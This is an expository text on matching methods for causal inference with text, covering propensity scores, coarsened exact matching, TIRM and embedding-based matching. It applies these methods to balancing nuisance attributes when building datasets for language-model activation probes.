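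A propensity score balances only the covariates that go into it. Mozer, Kaufman and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging text data for causal inference using electronic health records*, studied 2,625 intensive-care patients with sepsis, about half of whom had an ultrasound scan of the heart. They estimated the score from numerical records such as age and laboratory results, and used full matching with a caliper of 0.1 standard deviations. This balanced the numerical covariates adequately, but the doctors' and nurses' notes still differed between the groups. For example, the word "cardiac" and the names of certain heart and blood-pressure drugs appeared at different rates.

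The researchers then matched patients whose notes used similar words, within the same calipers. This improved the balance on the notes and kept the numerical covariates acceptably balanced. The estimated gain in 28-day survival was 9.2 percentage points with the score alone and 7.5 points with the notes added, each with a standard error of just under 3 points, so the two estimates are compatible. The procedure also makes the pairs more alike, because it uses the score only to limit who can be matched and then chooses among the candidates by how similar their notes are.

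### King and Nielsen's objection

Researchers have long disputed whether unlike pairs matter. In *Why Propensity Scores Should Not Be Used for Matching*, King and Nielsen (2019) argue that matching on the score often increases the imbalance it is meant to reduce.

They start by comparing two kinds of experiment. In a completely randomised experiment, the researcher assigns treatment at random among all the units. In a fully blocked one, she first groups units with the same covariates, then assigns treatment at random within each group. Both are unbiased, but the blocked experiment is more efficient. If she censored half of the 150 users above completely at random, she might by chance censor a larger share of the protest writers than of the pornography posters, which could not happen if she censored a random half of each group.

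Exact matching and CEM approximate a blocked experiment because they compare units with the same or similar covariates, while matching on the propensity score approximates only a completely randomised one. By the balancing theorem, treatment is unrelated to the covariates among units with the same score, as if assigned by lottery, and the score cannot be used to make those pairs more alike. King and Nielsen conclude that score matching leaves imbalance, often a large amount, that other methods could remove.

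Analysts prune poorly matched units, that is, discard them, to improve balance. This works at first because units with very different scores usually have different covariates too. Once the remaining groups resemble a completely randomised experiment, however, small differences in the score are almost unrelated to differences in the covariates. Tightening the caliper further then amounts to discarding units at random, which leaves smaller groups that differ more by chance. King and Nielsen show that imbalance can end up higher than in the original data.

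Imbalance matters because the analyst has to adjust for it with a statistical model, and different models give different answers. King and Nielsen call this model dependence. According to Wan, they fitted 512 different regressions to the same matched data, used the variance of the estimates to measure model dependence, and used the gap between the largest estimate and the truth to measure bias. An analyst who tried many models and reported the most favourable one would produce this bias.

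In the example of the protest writers and pornography posters, suppose the researcher matches all 60 uncensored users with 60 of the 90 censored ones. She expects 40 protest writers among the 60 matched censored users, but a random draw will typically be off by about two. Each one shifts the estimate by 0.1 points, so the typical error is about 0.2 points on an effect of 3. Now suppose noise makes the estimated scores vary slightly around 0.6, and she tightens the caliper until only 15 pairs are left. The typical error rises to about 0.9 points, even though every remaining pair has nearly identical scores. Matching on subject as well would eliminate this source of error in both cases.

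The unlike pair makes the estimate noisier without biasing it, and pruning on the score adds to the noise. A simulation by Roberts and colleagues shows the same pattern with real text. They took 3,201 articles on international relations and simulated a treatment with a known effect, using the presence of quantitative methods as a hidden confounder. They then tried to recover the effect from the text in 1,000 simulated datasets. Matching only on a treatment score derived from the words was about as biased as matching only on topics (−0.032 against −0.034, for a true effect of −0.2), but its mean squared error was more than twice as large. Subtracting the squared bias from each error leaves a variance about seven times as large for the score as for the topics.

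Roberts and colleagues have a more practical objection to unlike pairs. Matching on text has the advantage that researchers can read the matched documents and judge whether they are comparable. If a protest post is paired with a pornographic post, the pair could be a legitimate match on the score, or the classifier could have missed that censors remove nearly all pornography but only some protest posts. In the second case the estimate would be biased, and even an expert reader would find it hard to tell which case applied.

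### Chance and systematic imbalance

Wan's 2026 comparison of the score with CEM is also a reply to King and Nielsen. He accepts that units matched on the score can have different covariates but argues that these differences arise by chance. They are as likely to be positive as negative, so their average approaches zero as the number of pairs grows. The same is true of randomised trials, and nobody considers a trial biased because one group is slightly older by chance. But the imbalance that CEM leaves within its bins is systematic and remains in samples of any size.

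Wan therefore objects to how King and Nielsen measured imbalance. Their measures, such as the average distance between the two members of a pair, are never negative, so differences in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. When he kept the signs and averaged over many simulated samples, score matching gave better balance than CEM. He also rejects the test with 512 regressions, because the largest of many estimates is biased even if each one is unbiased, and an analyst who picks the most favourable model can get a misleading result even from a randomised trial. He would call a design model-dependent only if it needs a correct model to give an unbiased estimate. Score matching does well by that definition, since Wan proves that after exact matching on the true score, a simple difference in means converges to the ATT. So does a linear regression that includes any subset of the covariates,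 even if the outcome depends on them in a nonlinear way.

He does concede that score matching can be less efficient. If it yields $n$ pairs and exact matching on the covariates yields $m$, its relative efficiency in a linear model is

$$\frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_\nu^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2} \cdot \frac{n}{m},$$

where $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ is the variance of the outcome that the covariates do not explain and $\sigma_\nu^2$ is the variance due to covariate differences between units with the same score. When the two variances are equal, score matching needs twice as many pairs to do as well. The term $\sigma_\nu^2$ is zero if the covariates predict treatment and outcome in the same proportions, and it grows as the two sets of coefficients diverge. With many covariates, exact matching finds so few pairs that the score can easily come out ahead.

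The two sides largely describe different quantities. Wan describes balance averaged over many samples, while King and Nielsen are concerned with the single sample an analyst has, in which chance differences do not cancel. Wan's simulations also relied on a correct score model, which no one can be confident of having with thousands of words.

Someone training a probe also has only one sample, so the probe picks up any chance imbalance in it. Suppose again that one activation entry is 1 for long comments and 0 for short ones, and that matching on the score has made comments of either class equally likely to be long. A difference-of-means probe will still put a small random weight on length. If half of all comments are long, this weight has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.5/n}$ for $n$ comments per class. That is 0.02 with 1,000 comments per class, which is negligible next to the weight of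 0.6 in the unmatched example. With 50 per class it is 0.1, which is enough to matter if the concept's own signal is weak.

Shuffling the partners would not change this probe's direction, because the average of the differences within pairs equals the difference between the class averages. Unlike pairs are a bigger problem when a researcher inspects pairs individually or uses a method that treats each pair's difference as an example of the concept. For example, a toxic comment about football and a harmless one about taxes differ mostly in subject.

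### When the classifier is too accurate

Wan suggests estimating the score with flexible machine-learning methods when a simple regression might be wrong. With text, these methods can sometimes tell treated texts from untreated ones with near certainty. Such accuracy is usually desirable in a classifier, but here it is evidence that the two groups have little in common.

The link between accuracy and overlap follows from the definition of the score. The best possible classifier guesses "treated" when $e(X)$ is above one half and "untreated" otherwise, so it is right with probability $\max(e(X), 1-e(X))$. No classifier can be more accurate on new texts than the average of this quantity. If some classifier has accuracy $A$, then

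$$E\big[\min(e(X),\, 1-e(X))\big] \le 1 - A.$$

The left side is the average probability that a text is in the less likely group for texts of its kind. At 99% accuracy, this average is at most 1%. Matching requires texts that could plausibly have been in either group, and these must then be rare.

Roberts and colleagues note that positivity may fail in high-dimensional data, a result they credit to *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates*, by D'Amour and colleagues, and they leave the problem open. Positivity can fail because many weak differences between the groups add up to a strong one. Suppose the two groups are of equal size, and each word appears in 55% of the treated texts and 45% of the untreated ones, independently of the other words. Any single word is then only weak evidence of which group a text belongs to.

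| Words in the vocabulary | Accuracy of the best classifier | Texts with a score between 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 62% | 100% |
| 100 | 84% | 52% |
| 400 | 98% | 7% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 0.2% |

With 1,000 words, about one text in 500 has a score in the middle range. Collecting more texts does not change this share. Real words are correlated, so overlap disappears more slowly than in the table, but real vocabularies are also much larger.

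A caliper set in standard deviations does little to prevent unlike pairs here, because the logits spread out as the groups separate. In the last row of the table, their standard deviation over all texts is about 21, so the usual caliper of 0.2 standard deviations is 4.2. A text with a score of 0.50 could then match one with a score of 0.985. If we use weighting instead, a control with a score of 0.99 gets a weight of 99 in an ATT estimate, so a few such texts can determine the result.

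Using a weaker classifier, for instance by increasing the penalty on its coefficients, pulls the scores towards the middle, so more texts can be matched. But the true scores have not changed, and the balancing theorem does not apply to the new ones. The matched groups may still differ on every word that the weaker classifier ignores.

Leaving out covariates is safer when there is a reason to, such as that they have nothing to do with the outcome. A classifier trained to predict treatment will use any word that helps, including words of this kind, which reduce overlap without removing any confounding. Roberts and colleagues add that adjusting for text that affects the outcome only through the treatment can amplify the bias from unmeasured confounders.

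Wood-Doughty and colleagues tested whether more accurate propensity classifiers give better estimates of a treatment's effect. They generated synthetic texts whose wording depended on a hidden confounder, together with a treatment whose true effect was 0.1. Ignoring the confounder would give an estimate of −0.1, an error of 0.2. They then trained classifiers to predict treatment from the words and matched texts on the resulting scores. With a toy vocabulary of 16 words, more accurate classifiers tended to have smaller estimation errors (a correlation of −0.23). With text from the language model GPT-2, the correlation was slightly positive, at 0.11, and the average error stayed between 0.10 and 0.17 however strongly the confounder affected the text.

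They attribute this to overfitting rather than to lost overlap. They needed to estimate the probability of treatment given the confounder, but a classifier can get better at predicting treatment from words while its scores move further from that probability. Because the confounder is hidden in real data, no one can check how large the error is.

For a probing dataset, the overlap problem is most severe if the classifier uses the whole text. A classifier that predicts toxicity from all the words will rely on the insults, and almost no toxic comment will have a harmless partner with a similar score. The researcher can instead estimate the score only from nuisance attributes such as length, topic and formatting. If a classifier using only these attributes is still 95% accurate, the toxic and harmless comments barely overlap on them, and the researcher needs to collect different comments before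 matching can help.

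## Matching on topics, words and embeddings

The subject of a text is harder to measure than its length or formatting. To pair a toxic comment with a harmless one on the same subject, a researcher needs a way to decide when two texts are similar enough. Shared words are an imperfect guide, because two reports of the same plane crash may have few words in common, and two posts that mention a march may be about different events, such as a protest and a holiday parade.

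In *Matching with Text Data*, Mozer, Miratrix and colleagues (2019) divide text matching into three choices. The researcher chooses a text representation, which is the set of numbers that stands for each document; a distance, which measures how far apart two documents are; and a matching algorithm, which uses the distances to form pairs or groups.

Whether to match on topics, words or embeddings depends on what the researcher wants to hold constant. If a single keyword confounds the comparison, she can match on its count like any other covariate. Measuring frailty in medical notes might take a list of phrases, such as "wheelchair bound". The general methods below are for attributes that no list could cover, such as which of thousands of news stories an article reports.

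### Three representations

The simplest representation turns each document into a row of word counts, one for each word in the vocabulary, and word order is lost. The rows are long. The 3,361 news articles that Mozer and colleagues studied contained 34,397 different terms, and 10,726 remained after they dropped terms that appeared in fewer than four articles or more than 1,000. Researchers often multiply each count by a weight that is larger for rarer words, usually $\log(N/n_j)$, where $N$ is the number of documents and $n_j$ is the number that contain word $j$. This is called TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) weighting.

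A topic model shortens the rows by representing each document as a mixture of topics, where each topic is a probability distribution over words. It learns both the topics and the mixtures from the documents. A post might be 60% protests, 30% policing and 10% everything else. Roberts and colleagues compare this to the binning step of coarsened exact matching (CEM), except that a topic model coarsens across variables, treating "tax", "tariff" and "economic" as interchangeable signs of one topic. With more topics, matches become closer but harder to find.

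An embedding is a vector of a few hundred numbers that represents a text. It is computed by a neural network trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar content. Older methods look up a vector for each word and average them. Newer ones process the whole text, so they can take word order into account. Unlike topics, individual numbers in an embedding usually have no meaning that a researcher could inspect.

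### Distance, and what cosine similarity misses

CEM has a yes-or-no distance, because two documents either share a cell or do not. The alternatives give a number, and the researcher sets a caliper. The usual measure for text is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two document vectors $x$ and $y$:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{\sum_k x_k y_k}{\sqrt{\sum_k x_k^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_k y_k^2}}.$$

Cosine distance is one minus cosine similarity. For word counts, it is 0 when two documents use the same words in the same proportions and 1 when they share no words.

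Mozer and colleagues give the example that "Obama spoke" and "Obama wrote" are intuitively closer than "he spoke" and "he wrote", because "Obama" is more informative about the content than "he" is. On raw counts, straight-line (Euclidean) distance is the same for both pairs, and so is cosine similarity, at 0.5. Weighting the words separates the pairs. If "Obama" has a weight of 3, each verb 1 and "he" 0.5, the cosine similarity becomes 0.9 for the "Obama" pair and 0.2 for the "he" pair.

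Cosine similarity does not account for document length, because multiplying a vector by a constant does not change its angle. A 50-word comment has a similarity of 1 with the same comment pasted ten times. Topic proportions do not account for length either, and Roberts and colleagues note that two documents of very different lengths can match on them. They suggest adding length as a separate covariate if it is a confounder. This is essential for a probing dataset, since length is among the most common nuisance attributes.

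Negation barely changes word counts. "The food was good" has a similarity of 0.89 with "the food was not good", but only 0.5 with "the meal was excellent". If the researcher first removes very common words, these may include "not", which would make the first two sentences identical. This is an advantage for a sentiment probe, because a sentence and its negation differ in little besides sentiment. It is a problem when negation is a nuisance variable. If toxic comments contain more negations than harmless ones, matching on word counts will leave most of that difference.

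Roberts and colleagues point out that topics and word counts leave out word order, punctuation, spacing and font, among other things. Several of these are formatting attributes that a language model receives as input and a probe could learn.

Embeddings can reflect negation and formatting, but a distance between embeddings may still give them almost no weight. For vectors of length 1,

$$\lVert x - y \rVert^2 = 2\,(1 - \cos(x, y)).$$

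Suppose that writing a text as a bulleted list moves its embedding by 0.1 in a direction orthogonal to all other differences between texts. This adds 0.01 to the squared distance, or 0.005 to the cosine distance. With a caliper of 0.2, the formatting could differ in every pair and hardly affect which texts match. But if the activations contain a similarly small, consistent shift, a logistic regression probe can put a large weight on it. Close neighbours in an embedding space can therefore differ systematically in an attribute that a probe can easily detect, so a researcher who cares about a particular attribute should measure it and match on it directly.

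### Topical inverse regression matching

Roberts and colleagues designed topical inverse regression matching (TIRM) to address two kinds of confounding. Censors may react to a post's topic, or they may search for a word like "protest" and remove posts that contain it regardless of topic. Matching on topics alone can miss the second kind, and matching on a propensity score alone produces the dissimilar pairs described in the previous section. TIRM matches on both topics and a treatment score, in four steps.

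**Step 1: fit the topic model.** The researcher fits a structural topic model, which allows word probabilities to depend on attributes of the document. For each word position, the model assumes that the writer first draws a topic from the document's topic proportions $\theta_i$ and then draws a word from that topic. She enters treatment as a "content covariate", so treated and untreated writers can use different words for the same topic. The probability of word $c$ under topic $r$ is

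$$P(c \mid r, T_i) \propto \exp\!\left(m_c + \kappa^{\text{topic}}_{r,c} + \kappa^{\text{treat}}_{T_i,c} + \kappa^{\text{both}}_{T_i,r,c}\right).$$

Here $m_c$ reflects how common the word is overall. The three $\kappa$ terms adjust this for the topic, the treatment, and the combination of the two. For example, a censored post about marches might be more likely to contain "protest" and less likely to contain "parade" than an uncensored post with the same amount of that topic.

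**The second step extracts the topics as if every document were treated.** Because word probabilities now depend on treatment, the same text could get different topic proportions depending on its treatment label. The researcher therefore re-estimates the topic proportions of the untreated documents using the word probabilities for treated ones. This puts both groups on the treated group's scale, which suits an estimate of the ATT.

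**Step 3: compute the projection onto treatment.** Each document gets a score that adds up how strongly its words are associated with treatment and divides by the number of words $L_i$:

$$\rho_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\sum_{l=1}^{L_i}\left(\kappa^{\text{treat}}_{1,\,w_{il}} + \kappa^{\text{both}}_{1,\,z_{il},\,w_{il}}\right),$$

where $w_{il}$ is the word at position $l$ and $z_{il}$ is its topic. Nobody observes the topic of a single word, so the method averages over the topics in proportion to their estimated probabilities. For example, if "protest" has a total weight of 1.5 and "parade" −0.5, then two ten-word posts that differ only in this word have projections 0.2 apart, even if their topic proportions are the same. The name "inverse regression" comes from this step. A propensity model predicts treatment from words, whereas this model predicts words from treatment and then works backwards.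 Roberts and colleagues show that if the model is right and the topic of each word is known, the projection contains everything the words reveal about treatment.

In step 4, the researcher matches documents by running CEM on the topic proportions, the projection and any other covariates. By default, each topic has two bins, below and above 0.1, which roughly indicate whether the topic is present, and the projection has five or more. Matching is stricter than two bins per topic might suggest, because two documents must fall in the same bin for every topic, but some poor matches still get through. With 15 topics, a post that is 95% about protests could match one that is 15% about protests and divides the rest evenly among the other 14.

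### Simulations with a hidden confounder

Roberts and colleagues tested TIRM in the previous section's simulation, which used articles on international relations. The hidden confounder was whether an article used quantitative methods. They gave quantitative articles a 10% chance of treatment and other articles a 25% chance, and raised the outcomes of the quantitative articles by 0.5. The table gives the results over all 1,000 datasets. Coverage is the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true effect.

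| Matching on | Bias | Coverage | Mean squared error | Articles kept, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.113 | 0% | 0.0130 | 3,201 |
| Projection only | −0.032 | 46% | 0.0031 | 2,693 |
| Topics only | −0.034 | 55% | 0.0014 | 2,143 |
| Both (TIRM) | −0.022 | 83% | 0.0010 | 1,447 |

TIRM removed about 80% of the bias, compared with 70% for matching on topics alone, but it did so by discarding more than half of the articles, including over a third of the treated ones. Its estimates also varied somewhat more than those from topic matching. Because of the remaining bias, its confidence intervals missed the true value about three times as often as they should.

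Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that some features of the simulation favoured the method. The effect was the same for every article, which helps methods that discard many of them, as in the earlier simulation of CEM. The confounder was also probably easy to find in the text, since quantitative articles tend to use words such as "model", "estimate" and "data". An attribute like sarcasm would be a harder test.

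### Citations and censored posts

The same articles come from a 2013 study of whether scholars cite women less often, in which Maliniak, Powers and Walter found that articles written only by women received 4.7 fewer citations. Research assistants spent more than a year coding the articles' subjects and methods by hand so that the study could adjust for them. Roberts and colleagues replaced this coding with TIRM, using 15 topics, and also matched on the article's age, the type of journal and whether any author had tenure. They estimated a gap of 6.5 citations. The two figures describe somewhat different articles, because the women's articles kept after matching were three years older on average and 8 percentage points more likely to have a tenured author than the full set of women's articles.

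TIRM did better than exact matching on the hand-coded variables at balancing the words that best distinguished women's articles from men's. However, it made the balance substantially worse on many words that had distinguished the two groups only weakly. Roberts and colleagues expect these words to add little bias to an effect estimate. They may matter more in a probing dataset, because a probe can combine many weak signals. The researcher would have to check whether a classifier can still tell the groups apart by these words.

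For the censorship study, Roberts and colleagues fitted 100 topics to posts by 4,685 Weibo users. They matched censored posts only with uncensored posts from the same day that had a cosine similarity above 0.5, and also matched on the users' earlier posting and censorship rates. This left 879 posts. Before the matched post, the two groups had posts removed equally often. Afterwards, one type of removal notice appeared on 25% of the censored users' posts and 20% of the others', and a rarer type on 0.9% and 0.4%. The censored users did not post less. The censors may have flagged these users, or the users may have started to write about more sensitive subjects, but the data can't show which.

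Some of the matched posts are near copies. In one pair, both posts quote the same report about a 17-year-old weightlifter's failure at the Olympics, and the uncensored one adds a sentence criticizing the Chinese media. A less convincing pair concerns protests in the city of Shifang against a planned metal plant. The censored post describes a restaurant owner refusing to serve the police, and the uncensored one announces that the local government has cancelled the project. The posts share a topic and an event, but anyone reading them side by side can see that they take nearly opposite sides. The censors may well have removed the first because of its stance. If so, the pair does not satisfy conditional ignorability.

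### What readers count as a good match

Mozer and colleagues did such reading systematically. They took 1,796 articles from Fox News and 1,565 from CNN, published in 2014 and 2015, and treated the news source as the treatment. They matched the two groups in 130 ways, combining 26 text representations with five distance measures. Nine of the representations used word counts, 12 used topics and five used averaged word vectors. Five of the 130 procedures were versions of TIRM.

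Thirteen procedures found no matches. The other 117 found 30,647 different pairs, and more than three quarters of these pairs were each found by only one procedure, so the choice of procedure largely determined which articles were matched.

There were too many pairs to read, so the researchers sampled 505 and recruited 505 people online to rate them from 0 (unrelated) to 10 (covering the same event). The raters first practised on three example pairs. The researchers excluded 52 people who failed an attention check, and about nine people rated each pair.

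| Representation | Distance | Pairs found | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 topics and a treatment score | CEM, 2 bins | 1,605 | 1.4 |
| 30 topics and a treatment score | CEM, 3 bins | 50 | 5.7 |
| Word counts with TF-IDF weights | Cosine | 582 | 7.1 |

The first procedure found the most pairs of the 130 tested, but their quality was among the worst. Using three bins instead of two produced good matches but very few, and no intermediate setting was available. Cosine distance on word counts gave more and better matches than most alternatives, and changing the weighting or the choice of rare words to drop made little difference. Topic-based matches improved as the number of topics increased.

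This ranking depends on what the raters were looking for. Two articles about the same event usually share names, such as "AirAsia", which word counts preserve and a topic like "aviation" loses. Someone who only needs to balance broad subjects across two classes of comments doesn't need such closely matched pairs, and may prefer the method that keeps more comments. High ratings also don't guarantee an unbiased estimate, because readers may overlook the attribute that confounds the comparison. Mozer and colleagues recommend that researchers run their own evaluations rather than assume the method that did best in theirs will be best elsewhere.

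They also predicted the ratings from 104 distances for each pair and the squares of those distances, using a LASSO regression, a linear regression with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. It kept 19 of the 208 terms, and most of its accuracy came from two of them, the cosine distance on unweighted word counts and the cosine distance on 100 topics. On 472 other pairs from a separate survey, the predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the ratings. A researcher building a probing dataset could similarly have people rate a few hundred pairs for similarity of subject, fit a model to the ratings, and use it to compare matching procedures without anyone having to read more pairs. The model would probably work only for texts like those it was trained on.

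In a second test, the researchers ran the 130 procedures on the notes of 2,401 intensive-care patients. They measured match quality by the overlap in medical concepts that experts had helped to define, because lay readers cannot judge such notes. Cosine distance on word counts did best again.

### Embeddings and several neighbours

Averaged word vectors did reasonably well in the news experiment, but the best procedure using them scored 6.4, compared with 7.2 for the best procedure using word counts. Mozer and colleagues also tried ClinicalBERT, a language model trained on medical notes, in their later study of health records. They averaged its vectors over all the words in a patient's notes, which can easily obscure a single drug name among hundreds of words, and concluded that word counts captured the relevant clinical terms better.

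Embeddings did better on short scientific texts. In *Causal Matching with Text Embeddings*, Zhang, Kennard and colleagues (2023) studied ICLR, a machine-learning conference that introduced double-blind review in 2018, so reviewers could no longer see who had written a paper. Average scores fell by 0.25 points on a ten-point scale from 2017 to 2018, but the papers' subjects may also have changed. The researchers computed embeddings from titles and abstracts with SPECTER, a model trained on scientific papers, and matched the 490 papers from 2017 with the 910 from 2018.

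Their algorithm first groups 2017 papers on nearly the same subject, with cosine distances of at most 0.1. It then finds up to ten 2018 papers nearest to the centre of each group and averages their scores. The researchers set the caliper at 0.23, the smallest value that gave every 2017 paper a match. The adjusted difference was −0.17, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.29 to −0.05. This is the average effect on the papers that had single-blind review, and it still includes the effects of anything else that changed between the two years, such as the reviewers.

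To check the matches, three of the researchers looked at the titles of 100 papers from 2017, each with three candidates from 2018. One candidate was matched by embedding, one by propensity score and one at random, and the judges did not know which was which. They preferred the embedding match in 212 of 303 choices, or 70%, against 17% for the propensity score and 13% for the random draw. This is weaker evidence against the propensity score than it seems, because about 95% of papers fell into the middle one of five propensity strata, so a match within a stratum was nearly random. The comparison still confirms that papers with nearby embeddings are about similar things.

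A caliper wide enough to give every paper a match also admits distant matches, because some papers have no close neighbour. Zhang and colleagues allowed the algorithm to reuse 2018 papers, and it matched one paper on optimisation 55 times. If that paper's scores were unusual, they would count 55 times in the estimate. In a probing dataset, reuse on this scale would match one harmless comment to many toxic ones and give it too much influence, much like the large weights in the CEM example.

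TextMatch, from Kumar, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *CAUSALCITE*, also averages over several neighbours. It estimates how much an earlier paper contributed to the citations of a later paper that built on it. The counterfactual is how many citations the later paper would have received without the earlier one, which the method estimates from papers on the same subject that did not build on it. With $y_i$ as the logarithm of paper $i$'s citations and $m_i$ as its cosine similarity to the later paper $b$, the estimated effect is

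$$y_b - \sum_i \frac{m_i}{\sum_k m_k}\, y_i.$$

The method searches papers from the same year in a database of 206 million papers. It finds 100 candidates with a fast word-based search and ranks them by the similarity of their embeddings. The average includes up to ten papers with a similarity above 0.81.

A single neighbour gives a noisy estimate, because two papers on the same subject can have very different citation counts. Averaging ten reduces the variance of the comparison value to a tenth if the ten are independent. The weights matter much less. All similarities lie between 0.81 and 1, so no neighbour can count more than about 1.23 times as much as another. A researcher could apply this method to activations by subtracting the average activation of ten harmless neighbours from the activation of each toxic comment. The differences would be less noisy than those from single pairs, although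 the tenth neighbour would match the comment less closely than the first.

If no paper passes the threshold, TextMatch sets the counterfactual to zero, on the grounds that the later paper must be highly original. This credits all of the later paper's citations to the earlier paper. CEM would drop the later paper, which seems safer.

Kumar and colleagues found that the resulting scores agreed 80% of the time with researchers' own reports of which earlier papers had influenced them, compared with 71% for citation counts. The scores also correlated more strongly with awards for lasting influence (0.64 against 0.49). These results are useful evidence about the measure as a whole, but they cannot show how much confounding the matching removed, because nobody knows the true effect of one paper on another's citations.

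### Tests against known effects

To measure the remaining bias, researchers need data in which they have set the effect themselves. The ways of creating such data trade off realism against control. Roberts and colleagues kept real articles and simulated the treatment and outcome. Weld and colleagues, in a framework from 2020, inserted template-written posts into the real histories of social media users. Wood-Doughty and colleagues point out that a post is either inserted or not, so the researcher cannot smoothly vary how strongly the confounder affects the text. They therefore generated the texts themselves, as described in the previous section, so that they could control this strength.

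Their results for topic matching are discouraging. For sequences from the 16-word vocabulary, matching on topics reduced the error from 0.20 to as little as 0.01, provided the confounder strongly influenced the words. The error was between 0.12 and 0.20 for texts drawn from a topic model, and between 0.16 and 0.20 for text from GPT-2, where topic matching removed at most a fifth of the bias.

In two of the GPT-2 settings, a simple classifier trained on word counts could identify the hidden confounder from the text 85% of the time, yet topic matching still had an error of 0.18 in both. A topic model captures the main patterns in a collection of texts, and the confounder was not one of them. By contrast, topic matching removed 70% of the bias in the simulation by Roberts and colleagues, where the confounder was a style of research with its own vocabulary. The GPT-2 texts were also short continuations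 of phrases like "The child was known for", which provide little text from which to infer topics.

Wood-Doughty and colleagues had more success with a method that requires labels for the confounder. It trains a classifier to predict the confounder from the text, estimates the classifier's error rates on other labelled texts, and corrects the effect estimate for those errors. In the two settings above, the corrected estimates were off by 0.01 and 0.02. The comparison gives this method an advantage, because the others were not given the labels. Still, it suggests that if a researcher can name a nuisance attribute, labelling some texts for it is a better use of effort than relying on a general measure of similarity to capture it.

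### When the text contains the label

In the censorship study, treatment came after a post was written, but in a probing dataset the target concept is part of the text, so matching on a distance computed from the whole text also favors pairs that are alike in that concept.

Mozer and colleagues discuss the equivalent problem for an outcome that is part of the text. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether male and female reporters express different levels of positive sentiment, which she measures by words such as "happy". If she matches articles on their whole vocabulary, the matched articles will tend to use "happy" at similar rates, which hides any difference between the two groups.

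For a toxicity probe, the harmless comment closest to an insult probably also contains strong language, perhaps as friendly teasing or in a quotation. Suppose that one activation entry tracks hostility and averages 0.7 for toxic comments and 0.1 for harmless ones. Matching on the whole text might select mildly toxic comments averaging 0.5 and rude but harmless ones averaging 0.3. A difference-of-means probe's weight on hostility would then fall from 0.6 to 0.2, while any remaining difference in length would keep its full size. Annotators are also most likely to have mislabelled pairs that differ so little.

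Mozer and colleagues recommend matching on one part of the text and measuring on another, for example matching on nouns and measuring on adjectives. They did this in a study of political slant in 9,905 articles from 13 news outlets, which readers had rated for how much they favoured each party. To compare outlets on the same stories, they selected 150 articles from each by cosine distance, using only nouns and verbs to avoid matching on slanted language. Most of the differences in slant remained after matching, so they seem to come more from how the outlets covered stories than from which stories they chose. In a study of toxicity, matching only on nouns would not be enough to exclude toxic language, because many insults are nouns. The researcher would also have to remove a list of insults, as TextMatch removes phrases like "state-of-the-art" that might reveal a paper's success.

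Part of TIRM could also help. If a researcher fits the structural topic model with toxicity as the content covariate, the $\kappa^{\text{treat}}$ terms can absorb the insults, so a hostile comment about taxes and a polite one could get similar topic proportions even though their words differ. She would then match on these proportions, length and formatting, but not on the projection from step 3. The projection measures how toxic a comment's vocabulary is, so matching on it would remove the contrast the probe is supposed to learn.

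## Treating a concept label as a treatment

The previous sections used toxicity as the treatment and applied the matching algorithms unchanged. The more closely probing corresponds to estimating a treatment effect, the more of matching's guarantees carry over to probes.

In the analogy, the concept label $T$ is the treatment, with $T=1$ for a toxic comment and $T=0$ for a harmless one. A nuisance attribute $N$, such as whether the comment is long, is the covariate. The activation $x$ is the outcome, and each of its thousands of entries is also an outcome in its own right.

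### A probe as an effect estimate

Suppose a researcher pairs each of $n$ toxic comments with a harmless comment that has the same nuisance attributes. If $x_i$ is the activation of toxic comment $i$ and $x_{j(i)}$ is that of its partner, the matching estimate of the ATT is the average difference within pairs:

$$\widehat{\text{ATT}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(x_i - x_{j(i)}\right) = \mu_+ - \mu_-.$$

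Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average activations of the matched toxic and harmless comments. Their difference is also the direction of the difference-of-means probe, so each entry of that direction estimates the effect on the corresponding activation entry.

Some common problems with estimating effects are less serious here. A language model normally processes each comment separately, so one comment's activation can't depend on another comment's label. Hidden confounders are also less of a threat. Censors might keep a private list of troublemakers, but a model receives only the text. Anything that affects the activation must therefore be in the text, although the researcher may still overlook it.

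### The bias from a correlated nuisance

Klein uses a simple model of activations in his simulations:

$$x = Tu + Nv + \varepsilon.$$

The vector $u$ is the change in the activation when the concept is present, $v$ is the change when the nuisance is present, and $\varepsilon$ is noise unrelated to either. The two classes are equally large, and $\rho = P(N=1 \mid T=1) = P(N=0 \mid T=0)$ is the probability that $N$ and $T$ match. At $\rho = 0.5$ the concept and nuisance are unrelated, and at $\rho = 1$ they always occur together.

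The average activation is $u + \rho v$ for the positives and $(1-\rho)v$ for the negatives, so the difference-of-means probe is

$$\mu_+ - \mu_- = u + (2\rho - 1)v.$$

This is the decomposition from the background section, with $u$ as the ATT and $(2\rho-1)v$ as the selection bias. The probe contains $0.8v$ when $\rho = 0.9$ and no $v$ when $\rho = 0.5$. In the invented example of the toxicity probe that learned length, $\rho$ was 0.8, so the probe had a weight of 0.6 on length.

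We write $b$ for $2\rho-1$. More generally, $b$ is the difference between the two classes in how often the nuisance occurs. For example, negation words occur in 64% of the negative Amazon reviews that Klein uses for training and 30% of the positive ones, so $b$ is 0.34. Exact matching on the nuisance makes $b$ zero.

The effect on the probe's scores also depends on the angle between $u$ and $v$. Let both have length 1, and let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between them. The probe is $w = u + bv$. Adding the nuisance to a text raises its score by $w^\top v = c + b$, and adding the concept raises it by $w^\top u = 1 + bc$. As a share of the gap between the classes when the nuisance is equally common in both, the nuisance moves the score by

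$$\frac{c+b}{1+bc}.$$

| Cosine between concept and nuisance | $b=0$ ($\rho=0.5$) | $b=0.4$ ($\rho=0.7$) | $b=0.8$ ($\rho=0.9$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.96 |

Matching can move a probe from the right of this table to the left, but it cannot move it up. If the concept and nuisance directions have a cosine of 0.7, a probe trained on a perfectly matched dataset still responds to the nuisance 70% as strongly as to the concept. Klein found overlap of this size in restaurant reviews, where the directions for service sentiment and food sentiment had cosines of 0.65 to 0.83.

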